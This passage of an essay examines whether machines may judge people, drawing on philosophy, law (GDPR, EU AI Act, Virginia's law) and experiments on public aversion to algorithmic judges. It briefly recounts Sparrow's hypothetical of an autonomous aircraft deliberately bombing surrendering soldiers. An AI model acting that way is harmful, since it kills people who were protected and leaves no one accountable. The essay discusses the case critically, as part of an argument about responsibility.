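| Magistrate who secretly embezzles | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Traffic light | No | No | No | Over drivers |

Standing to blame never seems to occur alone, because anyone who blames must at least understand that somebody did wrong. Each of the other three can occur without the rest.

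Whether a machine has legal authority, whether its interests count, and whether it is fit to judge are separate questions. Machines' lack of legal authority doesn't show that they shouldn't judge, because a legislature could give them that authority, and the dispute is about whether it should. Nor would a machine be fit to judge just because its interests counted, since a baby's interests count and a baby can't judge a case.

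### Who may blame a thief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame distinguishes blaming people from judging them blameworthy. Tourists who read about a theft in a local newspaper may conclude that the offender behaved badly, but they lack the standing to confront the offender about it. A machine could reach the same conclusion, perhaps with better evidence.

So an objection about standing to blame applies only to verdicts that reproach someone, which a diagnosis or a finding that somebody qualifies for a pension does not do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, unlike mere penalties such as parking tickets. If he is right, the objection applies to criminal sentences.

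*Dismissing Blame* examines how people can accept that they were at fault and still refuse to answer to a particular blamer. Philosophers usually recognise three grounds for refusing: the blamer does the same thing, the blamer contributed to the wrong, or the wrong is none of the blamer's business. The first gives little reason to refuse the judgment of a machine that sentences thieves, since the machine has never stolen. The second gives little reason either, unless the machine's owner, such as a lender, contributed to the wrong. The third is a stronger objection, because it is harder to show that the wrong is the machine's business.

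The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that a criminal trial calls citizens to answer to their fellow citizens for wrongs that concern them all. On this view, standing to judge the theft depends on membership of a political community, not of a species. A foreign tourist lacks standing because the tourist belongs to another political community. The visitor from another planet also lacks it on arrival, but could acquire it by settling down, paying taxes and becoming a citizen.

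*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) is much more restrictive. It argues that moral duties require everyone involved to share authority over one another, and that AI can't take part because it "will never be constitutively equal with humans". It allows that AI may be a moral agent to some degree, but expressly requires participants to be human. That would exclude the visitor even after thirty years of good citizenship. It would also seem to imply that nobody could have a duty to keep a promise to the visitor, which is hard to believe. Katherine Forrest, a former American federal judge, made the point more loosely, saying that artificial intelligence "is of us, but not actually us", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, but It Can't Replace Them Yet*.

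Most recent philosophical work on AI and blame is about whether machines can deserve blame, not whether they may blame others. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can show the quality of their will (roughly, what they want and how much weight they give to others), and that this is enough to make them blameworthy in one sense. Smith and Vickers add that sufficiently sophisticated machines would join an existing moral community, so people should assess the machines' responsibility by that community's practices.

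If these philosophers are right, a machine might one day deserve blame. But deserving blame doesn't give anyone standing to blame others. A thief, for example, deserves blame but is badly placed to lecture another thief. Still, the work suggests how a machine might gain standing, because a being that others can call to account for its own wrongs is at least closer to being one that may call others to account.

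A community can also lend its standing to an outsider. Lord Sumption, who calls judging fundamentally human, sat until 2024 as a foreign judge on Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal. Hong Kong's law gave him authority there, and he could speak for its courts without being a Hongkonger. Perhaps a legislature could appoint a machine in the same way. The objection would then be that someone has to mean the reproach, which again depends on the capacity for sincerity.

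### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give the objection from standing a democratic form. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a democracy, people govern themselves, so when citizens are judged, the judgment should be a form of self-rule.
2. It is self-rule only if whoever decides could also be on the receiving end of such a decision.
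3. A machine could not be, since nobody can put it on trial.
4. So machines should not judge citizens, however well they do it.

Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour this week knows she could be on trial next year, which gives the decision what they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They admit that juries didn't arise for this reason, but consider it one of the best reasons for keeping them.

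Judges fit the argument less well than jurors. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved without a hearing a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. The girl was told she was having her appendix out. When she later sued, the US Supreme Court held in 1978 that the judge was immune because approving the request was a judicial act. American judges therefore need not fear being sued for their rulings, even terrible ones. But they can still be prosecuted for theft, so a judge who tries a thief could be tried for the same crime, which is the reversal that matters most to the thief.

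Suppose a country went further and exempted its judges from all prosecution for life. That would be bad, mainly because the judges might become corrupt or forget what it is like to be at the mercy of a court. If they stayed honest and humane, few people would think that all their sentences were void. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who also wrote about the Martian judge, makes a similar reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. The paper grants that democracy requires role reversal when the judges are human, but argues that role reversal serves further ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways.

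Foreign arbitrators are a different sort of counterexample. A Swiss engineer may decide a dispute between a Brazilian company and a Korean one over a kind of contract the engineer will never sign. The companies accept this because they chose the arbitrator. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could fairly reply that a thief does not choose the court, and that their argument concerns what a state does to people by force.

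International criminal courts are a harder case for defenders of role reversal. The tribunal that tried Momčilo Perišić could try only crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, and its judges came from all over the world, so in practice they would never be its defendants. When Slobodan Milošević refused to recognise the tribunal in 2001, he complained that the UN General Assembly had not set it up. That complaint was about legal authority, and he could have made it even if the judges had been Serbs. But the tribunal wasn't a democracy judging its own citizens, and a defender of role reversal may regard it as a regrettable second best.

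Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. To be a real defendant, a machine would need something to lose. A legislature could make machines liable to prosecution, and a court could convict one of fraud and switch it off for six months. But if those six months meant nothing to the machine, the trial would be only a ceremony, and no one would feel that the machine now sat in judgment as one of us. The objection is therefore about standing but depends partly on a capacity. It passes the equal-performance test, but it would not exclude a visitor who lived under the same laws as everyone else and dreaded prison.

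Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), adds that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. The first claim is plausible, since a juror who can imagine being on trial may go easier on the defendant. But mercy doesn't depend on role reversal. The British king has a prerogative of mercy, which ministers exercise for him, and no court in the country can try him. For centuries, monarchs in an even safer position pardoned people, and those pardons were merciful when the motive was. If a machine can't show mercy, the reason is more likely to be that it lacks the motive than that it faces no risk of being judged.

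### Who answers for the verdict

When a human magistrate passes an unjust sentence, the offender knows whom to blame. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer robots* that nobody would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime.

His example is an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence, which deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing and had reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

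- **The programmers.** They may have warned buyers that the machine could choose wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous machine learns from experience and makes choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** Officers who fire artillery accept the risk that a shell will go astray. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
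- **The machine.** Being responsible means being a fit object of punishment, and punishment requires suffering. An engineer could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Unless it suffered in a way that could move us to pity, a victim's family would be right to say that nobody had punished it.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to be responsible. He thinks it wrong to use such weapons, because respect for enemies requires at least that someone can be responsible for killing them. The families of those killed are also entitled to know who decided and why.

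Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. It applies quite differently in a court than on a battlefield. Sparrow expected armies to give up human supervision because combat would become too fast for people, while a court can wait a week for a magistrate to read the file. Sparrow's warning that the problem returns when a human relies on a machine's information also applies in court. A magistrate who trusts a summary that leaves out the lender's threats is in much the same position as a pilot who trusts a display that wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile.

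A more serious difference is that courts do not punish judges for honest mistakes. If a careful magistrate gives the debtor nine months and an appeal court thinks three would have been right, the court changes the sentence and the magistrate goes on sitting. So human courts would also fail a rule that someone must be punishable for every wrong verdict. At present, offenders can expect that someone will explain the sentence, that someone can correct it, and that someone will compensate them if it has done serious harm.

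Institutions can do most of this. States compensate people their courts have wrongly imprisoned, and companies pay for injuries their employees cause, even when no director was watching. It seems fair to treat a court that installs a machine the same way, because the court chose the machine and benefits from it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts Sparrow's premise that punishment can't mean the same for a machine, but concludes that responsibility must therefore stay with the people and organisations that develop and use it. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has accepted liability.

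Australia's Robodebt scheme tested this reply. From 2015 the government calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. It eventually refunded or cancelled more than a billion Australian dollars, and in 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and officials by name. So the state did answer for the scheme, but it took years, and some of the people it had wronged had died by then. It helped that the rule was simple enough for anyone to see the mistake. If the system had learned its own way of assessing claims, the commission could still have found out who bought it and who ignored the complaints, but perhaps not why it had assigned a debt to a particular person.

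The institution's reply therefore closes the gap for compensation and for the decision to use the machine. It closes the gap for the individual verdict only if somebody can give the real reasons for that verdict, and nobody could do this for the Pentagon systems that worried Weizenbaum.

### Whether a machine's verdict is an insult

Some critics think that a machine's verdict would wrong the person judged even if it was correct and someone was accountable for it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this argument about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether letting them decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they complied with the laws of war and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He thought that a human being has to make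 the decision and take responsibility for each death, and that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality".

Heyns mentioned courts only in passing. He observed that people let machines make decisions that require mechanical observation, such as line calls in tennis, but not decisions that require value judgments, such as those in a trial. He also noted the reluctance in legal systems to try people in their absence, and took it as a sign that grave decisions call for contact between people.

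His argument is somewhat weaker when applied to courts. A soldier whom a weapon has selected can't plead with it or appeal, and the result is final, whereas the offender in the debt case has a lawyer, a hearing and a second court to appeal to. But a criminal sentence expresses a judgment of the offender's character, unlike selection by a weapon, so a person might reasonably find the sentence more insulting, though much less frightening.

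Human Rights Watch, much like Skerker and colleagues, objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand what a life is worth. It calls this understanding "uniquely human", but its reason is that machines are not alive, which would not rule out the visitor. The objection is therefore about a capacity.

The dignity objection also has to deal with ordinary practices in which nobody recognises the person as a person. In December 1969 American officials drew capsules containing dates of birth from a glass jar to decide which young men the army would call up first, and those men could be sent to Vietnam. Many people thought the draft was wrong, but they seldom complained that being chosen by lottery was an insult. A defender of the objection can reply that a lottery doesn't judge people, because it makes no claim about them.

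Fixed penalties do make a claim about a person. A speed camera leads to a notice saying that a particular driver broke the law, perhaps without any official having thought about that driver. Many people find this annoying, but few feel degraded by it. As with parking fines, nobody expects the driver's circumstances to affect the penalty. In the debt case, people do expect individual circumstances to matter, so being processed like a speeding driver would be a real loss.

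The indifferent official is the hardest case. A clerk who stamps a refusal without looking up could have recognised the applicant and didn't bother. That is surely a worse snub than any from a machine, which has no attention to withhold. If an official's failure to recognise someone insults them because the official could have done better, then a machine that could not have done better does not seem able to insult anyone.

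The insult would have to come from whoever put the machine there. Suppose people who can afford a fee get a human judge, and everyone else gets a machine. The poor could fairly infer that the state doesn't think them worth a person's time, even if the machine is the better judge. If the machine tried ministers and bankers too, the inference would be much weaker. Tamez and Symons distinguish dignity as the intrinsic worth of every human being from an older idea of dignity as rank or social standing. A machine's verdict may fail to respect a person's intrinsic worth, but it can't reduce it. A two-tier court would, however, lower some people's rank.

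*Robots and Respect* (2016) makes a related point in reply to a later article by Sparrow. It argues that autonomous weapons show no more disrespect than weapons armies already accept, so disrespect cannot be what distinguishes them. Sentencing machines may likewise be no more disrespectful than the worst of our existing bureaucracy. That doesn't make either respectful, and a person can consistently dislike both.

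### Persuasion and the rule of law

If an offender is owed a good explanation, one might choose the judge that gives the best explanations. Volokh proposes roughly this. He thinks expert panels should assess AI judges on points of law by how persuasive their opinions are, though he uses a different test for findings of fact. He reasons that a program able to write winning briefs is nearly a judge already, because it could write the best argument for each possible result and choose the result with the most persuasive argument. If the panel is persuaded, he says, its members have concluded that the result is correct.

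Volokh's panel may be persuaded by a program's opinion and still be wrong. When persuasive writing takes effort and the writer believes what is written, persuasiveness is some evidence that a result is right. It is weaker evidence when a program can write a good opinion for either side in a minute, especially if engineers have trained the program to persuade. The panel should at least read the program's best argument for the losing side as well. An offender can also be out-argued without getting justice, as can happen when the other side has a better lawyer.

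Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026) relies on predictability instead. He imagines a country founded in 2030 whose human legislators write the laws and whose courts consist of a language model, Judge.AI, which by then interprets statutes better than the median federal judge. People can also find out in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute and nothing else, have to welcome this arrangement.

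Advance rulings would help a small business that wants to know whether a contract is lawful. They suit sentencing less well. Someone in debt to a violent lender could ask Judge.AI what the penalty would be for stealing exactly the sum owed, and then decide whether it was worth it. There is also less legal text to apply in sentencing, because the law leaves so much of the choice to the judge.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas thinks that arguments of this type focus too much on outputs. The rule of law requires decisions that conform to the law, but he holds that it also concerns how officials reach them, and he names explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He concludes that replacing judges with machines could have drawbacks that a comparison of verdicts would miss, but he does not rule out replacing them.

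Any one of these three considerations could fail without the others failing. A lack of explainability is a technical limit, because a machine is explainable if its stated reasons are its real reasons. Answerability requires somebody who can take responsibility for the decision, whether the judge or the court. Reciprocity is the closest of the three to an objection about standing, because it concerns a relation between two parties who are both subject to the law. Volokh could accept that answerability and reciprocity matter and still ask how much longer a defendant should wait in custody to get them. Tasioulas leaves room for that question, and the answer may well differ between a parking appeal and a murder trial.

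### A right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examined whether people should have a legal right to be judged by a person and considered four possible grounds for it.

- **Accuracy.** Human decisions might contain fewer errors across the population. Often they don't, and where machines do worse, the remedy is a better machine.
- **Taking part.** People have an interest in being heard and given reasons. But many human decisions offer neither, and a process that uses a machine can offer both.
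- **Individual treatment.** A machine sorts people by what they share with others. Human officials generalise too, usually without saying so.
- **Effects on other people.** Machine decisions may harm third parties or society at large. Such harms call for regulation, and they don't obviously give the person judged a right to a human.

Huq concluded that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that people can test and challenge in court for accuracy, bias and fair procedure. Thomsen (2020) goes further in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, arguing that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that using one is permissible in principle.

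Huq was writing mostly about predictive tools, such as those courts use to decide bail. Bail depends largely on whether the defendant will come back for trial, so it seems a defendant should want a right to a well-calibrated prediction. But a court that sentences someone also blames them, and calibration has no bearing on who may do that. Thomsen's argument has the same gap, because one can accept that a program comes closer to the just sentence and still think the community has to impose it through someone who can speak for its members. Huq's doubts are therefore convincing for most of the decisions that governments now automate, but less convincing for the few that condemn people.

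### The rules in force

Legislators began restricting automated verdicts before most of this philosophy was written. A French law of 1978 forbids courts to base any decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. The law makes no exception for accurate processing, so it passes the equal-performance test. It is hard to say whether the legislators were thinking of a capacity or of standing, because nobody in 1978 was asking them about a case that separates the two, such as a visitor from another planet.

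Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A separate directive for the police and criminal courts also lets national law authorise automated decisions if the person can obtain human intervention.

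A rule that a legislature can lift in this way doesn't depend on the idea that machines lack standing to decide about people. It fits better with a fear of uncorrected mistakes, which is a technical-limit objection, and a wish for somebody to answer for them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, so companies cannot avoid the rule by having a person copy down the machine's answer. The United Kingdom moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

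The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if they do similar work in arbitration and mediation. Their makers have to meet standards for data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, all of which address technical limits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. The Act's preamble also says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", without saying that this will change when the machines improve. Taken literally, the word "human" would rule out the visitor too, which suggests an objection about standing, though a drafter who only meant "not a machine" would have chosen the same word.

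Virginia passed a law in 2025 that requires a human to make every decision on bail, sentencing and parole, whatever an AI tool recommends. That year the High Court of Kerala, in India, told the state's lower courts not to use AI to reach findings or judgments under any circumstances. Both rules would apply even to a machine as good as the best judge, but neither specifies what that machine would lack, so they are compatible with objections about capacity, standing and who answers for the result.

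Most deployed systems do not decide alone. In 2019 the press reported that Estonia was building a robot judge for small claims, but in 2022 its justice ministry denied that any such project existed. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided only on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The program assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. The parties' consent addresses the objection about standing, as it does for the Swiss engineer, and the human's review and signature address errors and who is responsible for them.

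How much a signature achieves depends on how much the signer reads before signing. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, published in February 2026, says overworked courts will probably find the temptation to use AI on cases irresistible, and predicts that this will happen soon and at scale if it isn't happening already. Even where the law requires a human to decide, it is hard to detect when that person has left the decision to the AI.

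French arbitration law excludes machines almost by accident. Only a natural person, meaning a human being, may serve as an arbitrator, and an organisation named by the parties can only administer the case. Companies can own property, sign contracts and answer for harm, so the institutional reply to Sparrow fully applies to them, yet they still may not judge. The rule requires an identifiable individual to decide, so it would also exclude a machine that had a bank account and insurance.

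## What experiments show about people's own objections

Laws that reserve verdicts for humans seldom specify what a machine would lack. People who object to machine judges may not be able to explain their objection either, since it is hard for them to tell whether they doubt a machine's skill or dislike being judged by something that feels nothing. Psychologists can partly separate these reasons by changing one detail of a story at a time.

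Suppose a thousand people read about the debt case, and the offender is fined in every version. Half read that a magistrate imposed the fine and half that a computer did. If the second group finds this less acceptable, the fine itself can't be the reason, because both groups read about the same one. The researchers can then change how they describe the computer. If people object less when it has a better record than magistrates, their objections were at least partly about a technical limit. If they object less when they believe the computer feels compassion, their objections were about a capacity. Objections that remain after both changes might be about standing, but testing that would require a version with a caring judge who isn't human, and researchers have mostly compared machines only with people.

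Such experiments can show what people's reactions depend on, but not whether the reactions are justified. If most people objected to left-handed judges, an experiment could measure that objection precisely, but the result would not be evidence that left-handed people judge badly.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran a series of these experiments with people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the decision. In the surgery story, a car had hit a child, and nobody could reach his parents. An operation might save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him. In the drone story, an officer or a computer decided whether to fire a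 missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | People recruited | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving decisions | None given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None given | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike | Four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike | Good for half the readers, bad for the rest | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
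| Surgery | The child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human every time. In the larger drone study, a good outcome made both the officer and the computer more acceptable, but the gap between them remained. The computer whose patient recovered scored slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died. That comparison is rough because the two surgery studies described the doctor differently.

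A good outcome does not imply equal performance, though. Someone can be glad that the child recovered and still think the computer was lucky and would probably fail the next child.

### Thinking, feeling and a better record

Bigman and Gray also asked participants to rate how much the human or machine could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.7 out of 5 for thinking and 1.2 for feeling. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap in acceptability goes along with the gap in each of these ratings. For parole, perceived thinking accounted for about half of the gap in acceptability and perceived feeling for about a tenth. Neither explained the remaining 40%. Perceived feeling mattered more in the drone studies, where it accounted for between half and two-thirds of the gap. Perceived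 feeling had no detectable effect in the case where the surgery succeeded.

Even where feeling seems to matter, people who object that a computer lacks it may mean that the computer lacks skill. The parole story mentioned the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony. A participant who thought that the computer could not feel empathy may have worried only that it would not detect whether the convict was sorry, which is a technical-limit objection. Alternatively, participants who disliked the idea of using a computer may have rated it lower on every question.

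Changing how much the machine seems to feel is more informative. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to a recording of the medical computer. Some heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, while others heard it speak expressively and claim to have them. Its acceptability was nearly the same in both versions, at 2.29 for the flat one and 2.43 for the expressive one. But few listeners believed the expressive version, which still scored below 2 out of 5 for feeling, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine they thought could feel.

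They had more success with a human. In another version of the drone story, everyone read about an officer who was described as either more or less able to feel. People found the officer about half a point less acceptable when he was described as less able to feel. So some of the objection isn't specific to machines, and it would probably also apply to the psychopathic judge. However, the gap between an officer and a computer was at least 1.12 points in the other drone studies, so a lack of feeling in a human reduced acceptability much less than being a machine did.

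Skill made a large difference when people could compare it directly. In one experiment, 201 people chose whether a doctor or the computer should decide about the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, which is about as close as these studies come to the equal-performance test, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% still chose the doctor. The first result doesn't show how strongly people preferred the doctor, because they only chose between two options. For most of them, the preference evidently mattered less than twenty extra successes in a hundred.

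The computer's better record didn't help when participants rated only one decision-maker and had no choice to make. It didn't help the doctor either, so this version may just show that people pay little attention to success rates they see in isolation. Courts could not easily offer the direct comparison, because nobody knows how to count successful sentences.

Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people whether the doctor alone, the computer alone or the doctor with the computer's advice should decide about the surgery. Sixty-four chose the doctor with advice, 32 the doctor alone and four the computer alone. Most people were therefore content for a machine to recommend, as the Malaysian sentencing aid does, as long as a human decided.

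### Different standards for people and machines

People may also judge the same act differently depending on whether a person or a machine did it. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave dozens of scenarios to 5,904 Americans, describing the same action as a person's to some participants and as a machine's to others. Their main finding was that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Participants tended to excuse a person who caused harm by accident, but not a machine.

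A court that used a machine could expect the same reaction. Suppose an offender's children lose their home because of a prison sentence, and nobody foresaw it. Many people would forgive a magistrate who had meant well, but fewer would forgive a machine, even though the harm to the children would be the same.

The difference sometimes favours machines. In scenarios about biased hiring, admissions and promotion, Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants condemned humans more strongly than machines, largely because they thought the humans had intended the unfairness. Participants also gave humans more credit for correcting a bias. If this carries over to courts, the public might complain too little about a biased machine, since a defendant serves the same extra months whether or not anyone intended the bias.

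Participants also tended to place responsibility higher up the chain of command when a machine had done the work. This fits the view that a court should answer for the machine it installs, and it suggests that the public doesn't share Sparrow's worry that nobody would be to blame.

Findings of this type do not always replicate. In an earlier experiment by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Tufts, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway mine train towards one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance. Results can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, a 2023 study, participants rated a choice as less moral when an AI had made it, but no less permissible and no more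 wrong.

### Moral reasoning from a hidden source

Bigman and Gray's studies came before chatbots that could argue about right and wrong, so participants had to imagine how a machine would reason. Researchers can now show people a machine's actual reasoning and hide its source. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, using a version of the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser had considered in 2000.

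In one study, 286 American participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair and a student had written the other. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, among other things, but saw no clear difference in compassion. After they were told, 80% correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time.

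GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have identified it as the machine because its answers were better, a problem the test's inventors had foreseen, though its word choice and slightly longer answers may also have revealed it. Its answers were compared with the best answers from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course, which is fairly weak competition.

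The result on compassion counts against the view that readers can sense a lack of care in writing. But it doesn't show that care is unimportant to them, because the participants assumed that a human had written both passages. When the researchers asked openly about AI, the same participants were rather unwilling to consult a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), including Gray, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against a much stronger opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that people who didn't know the source of the advice rated GPT-4o above Appiah on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. They add that GPT-4o may have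 seen some of the columns in training.

For their own comparison, Meincke and colleagues used GPT-4 and 20 columns that appeared after its release. In a pilot study, the raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Without knowing the source, the raters as a whole found the two kinds of advice about equally useful. The main experiment then divided 642 people into three groups:

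- **Before seeing any advice**, people said they would prefer AI to a human expert for 27% of the dilemmas.
- **With both answers in front of them, labelled**, they chose the AI's for 47%.
- **With the same answers but no labels**, they chose the AI's for 54%.

The first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the other two said which answer was more useful to the reader. Comparing their answers therefore doesn't show that people's aversion mostly disappears once they see how good the advice is, since someone can find a machine's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the label itself reduced how often people chose the AI's answer by about seven percentage points.

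The seven-point penalty is modest, but it might not stay that small for a sentencing machine, because an offender has to serve the sentence, while readers of an advice column can ignore the advice. The models in these studies are also old. Even *A moral Turing test*, which appeared in August 2026, used answers from GPT-3.5 models. People might well prefer the advice of current models by a wider margin, but better advice wouldn't necessarily remove a penalty that comes from the label.

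### A day in robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked about judges directly in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In every story, a man called John Smith loses. An arbitrator refuses him a refund on a $2,500 camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker is either a human or an algorithm, and both are described as highly competent. The stories also differ in whether John gets a hearing and whether the reasoning is easy to follow. A hearing with the algorithm means talking to a computer that transcribes his words.

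In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and they rated it about half a point lower when an algorithm made the decision than when a human did. The gap was 0.35 for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, as one would expect if people minded machines more when a decision involves blame. But the differences between these gaps were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the pattern is real.

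The second experiment, with 5,086 people, covered only bail. People rated the algorithm 0.58 lower than the human on fairness. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30, with no detectable difference between human and algorithm in either effect. People therefore saw an algorithm that offered both as about as fair as a human who offered neither.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting", and it could matter in practice, since many overworked courts give people neither a proper hearing nor clear reasons. But people still rated a human judge who offered a hearing and clear reasons higher than an algorithm that did the same, which is the comparison the equal-performance test requires. The article's discussion describes the offsetting result as being about sentencing, but the experiment measured it for bail, which depends largely on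 prediction.

They also found that beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decision-maker had considered the facts for 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had felt able to put his case for only 2%. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach similarly found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained differences in how fair people considered decisions in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement.

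Most of the objection appears to be technical, so building better machines could resolve it, but this reading is uncertain because participants rated the algorithm as less accurate than the human even after reading that it was very accurate. They may not have believed the description, or they may have disliked being judged by an algorithm for some other reason and given accuracy as the easiest fault to name. Experimenters can't make participants imagine a machine that judges as well as the best human, even though philosophers can stipulate one.

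Nearly all these participants were judging someone else's case, and people who face punishment themselves may feel differently. In an experimental game with penalties, players who had seriously broken the rules preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Players found the two about equally fair, except that a human who chose a lighter penalty seemed fairer. They may have valued mercy more when a person had chosen to show it.

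### A human who barely looks

A later study, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), also found that people rated decisions by AI judges as significantly less fair than those by human judges. People rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like those made by a human alone.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested this combination in two experiments with 7,651 people, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap disappeared when a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, even when that human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. It closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

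This is hard to explain if people object mainly to machines' mistakes, because someone who barely looks at a recommendation will catch few errors. Participants may have assumed that any human check is a good one, or they may have wanted a person to be in charge and answer for the decision, whether or not that person improved it. The second explanation would fit an objection about answerability or standing, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

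Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Many of their participants would be satisfied if a magistrate signed the machine's nine-month sentence without reading the debt case, but the offender would still go to prison without anyone having considered the lender's threats.
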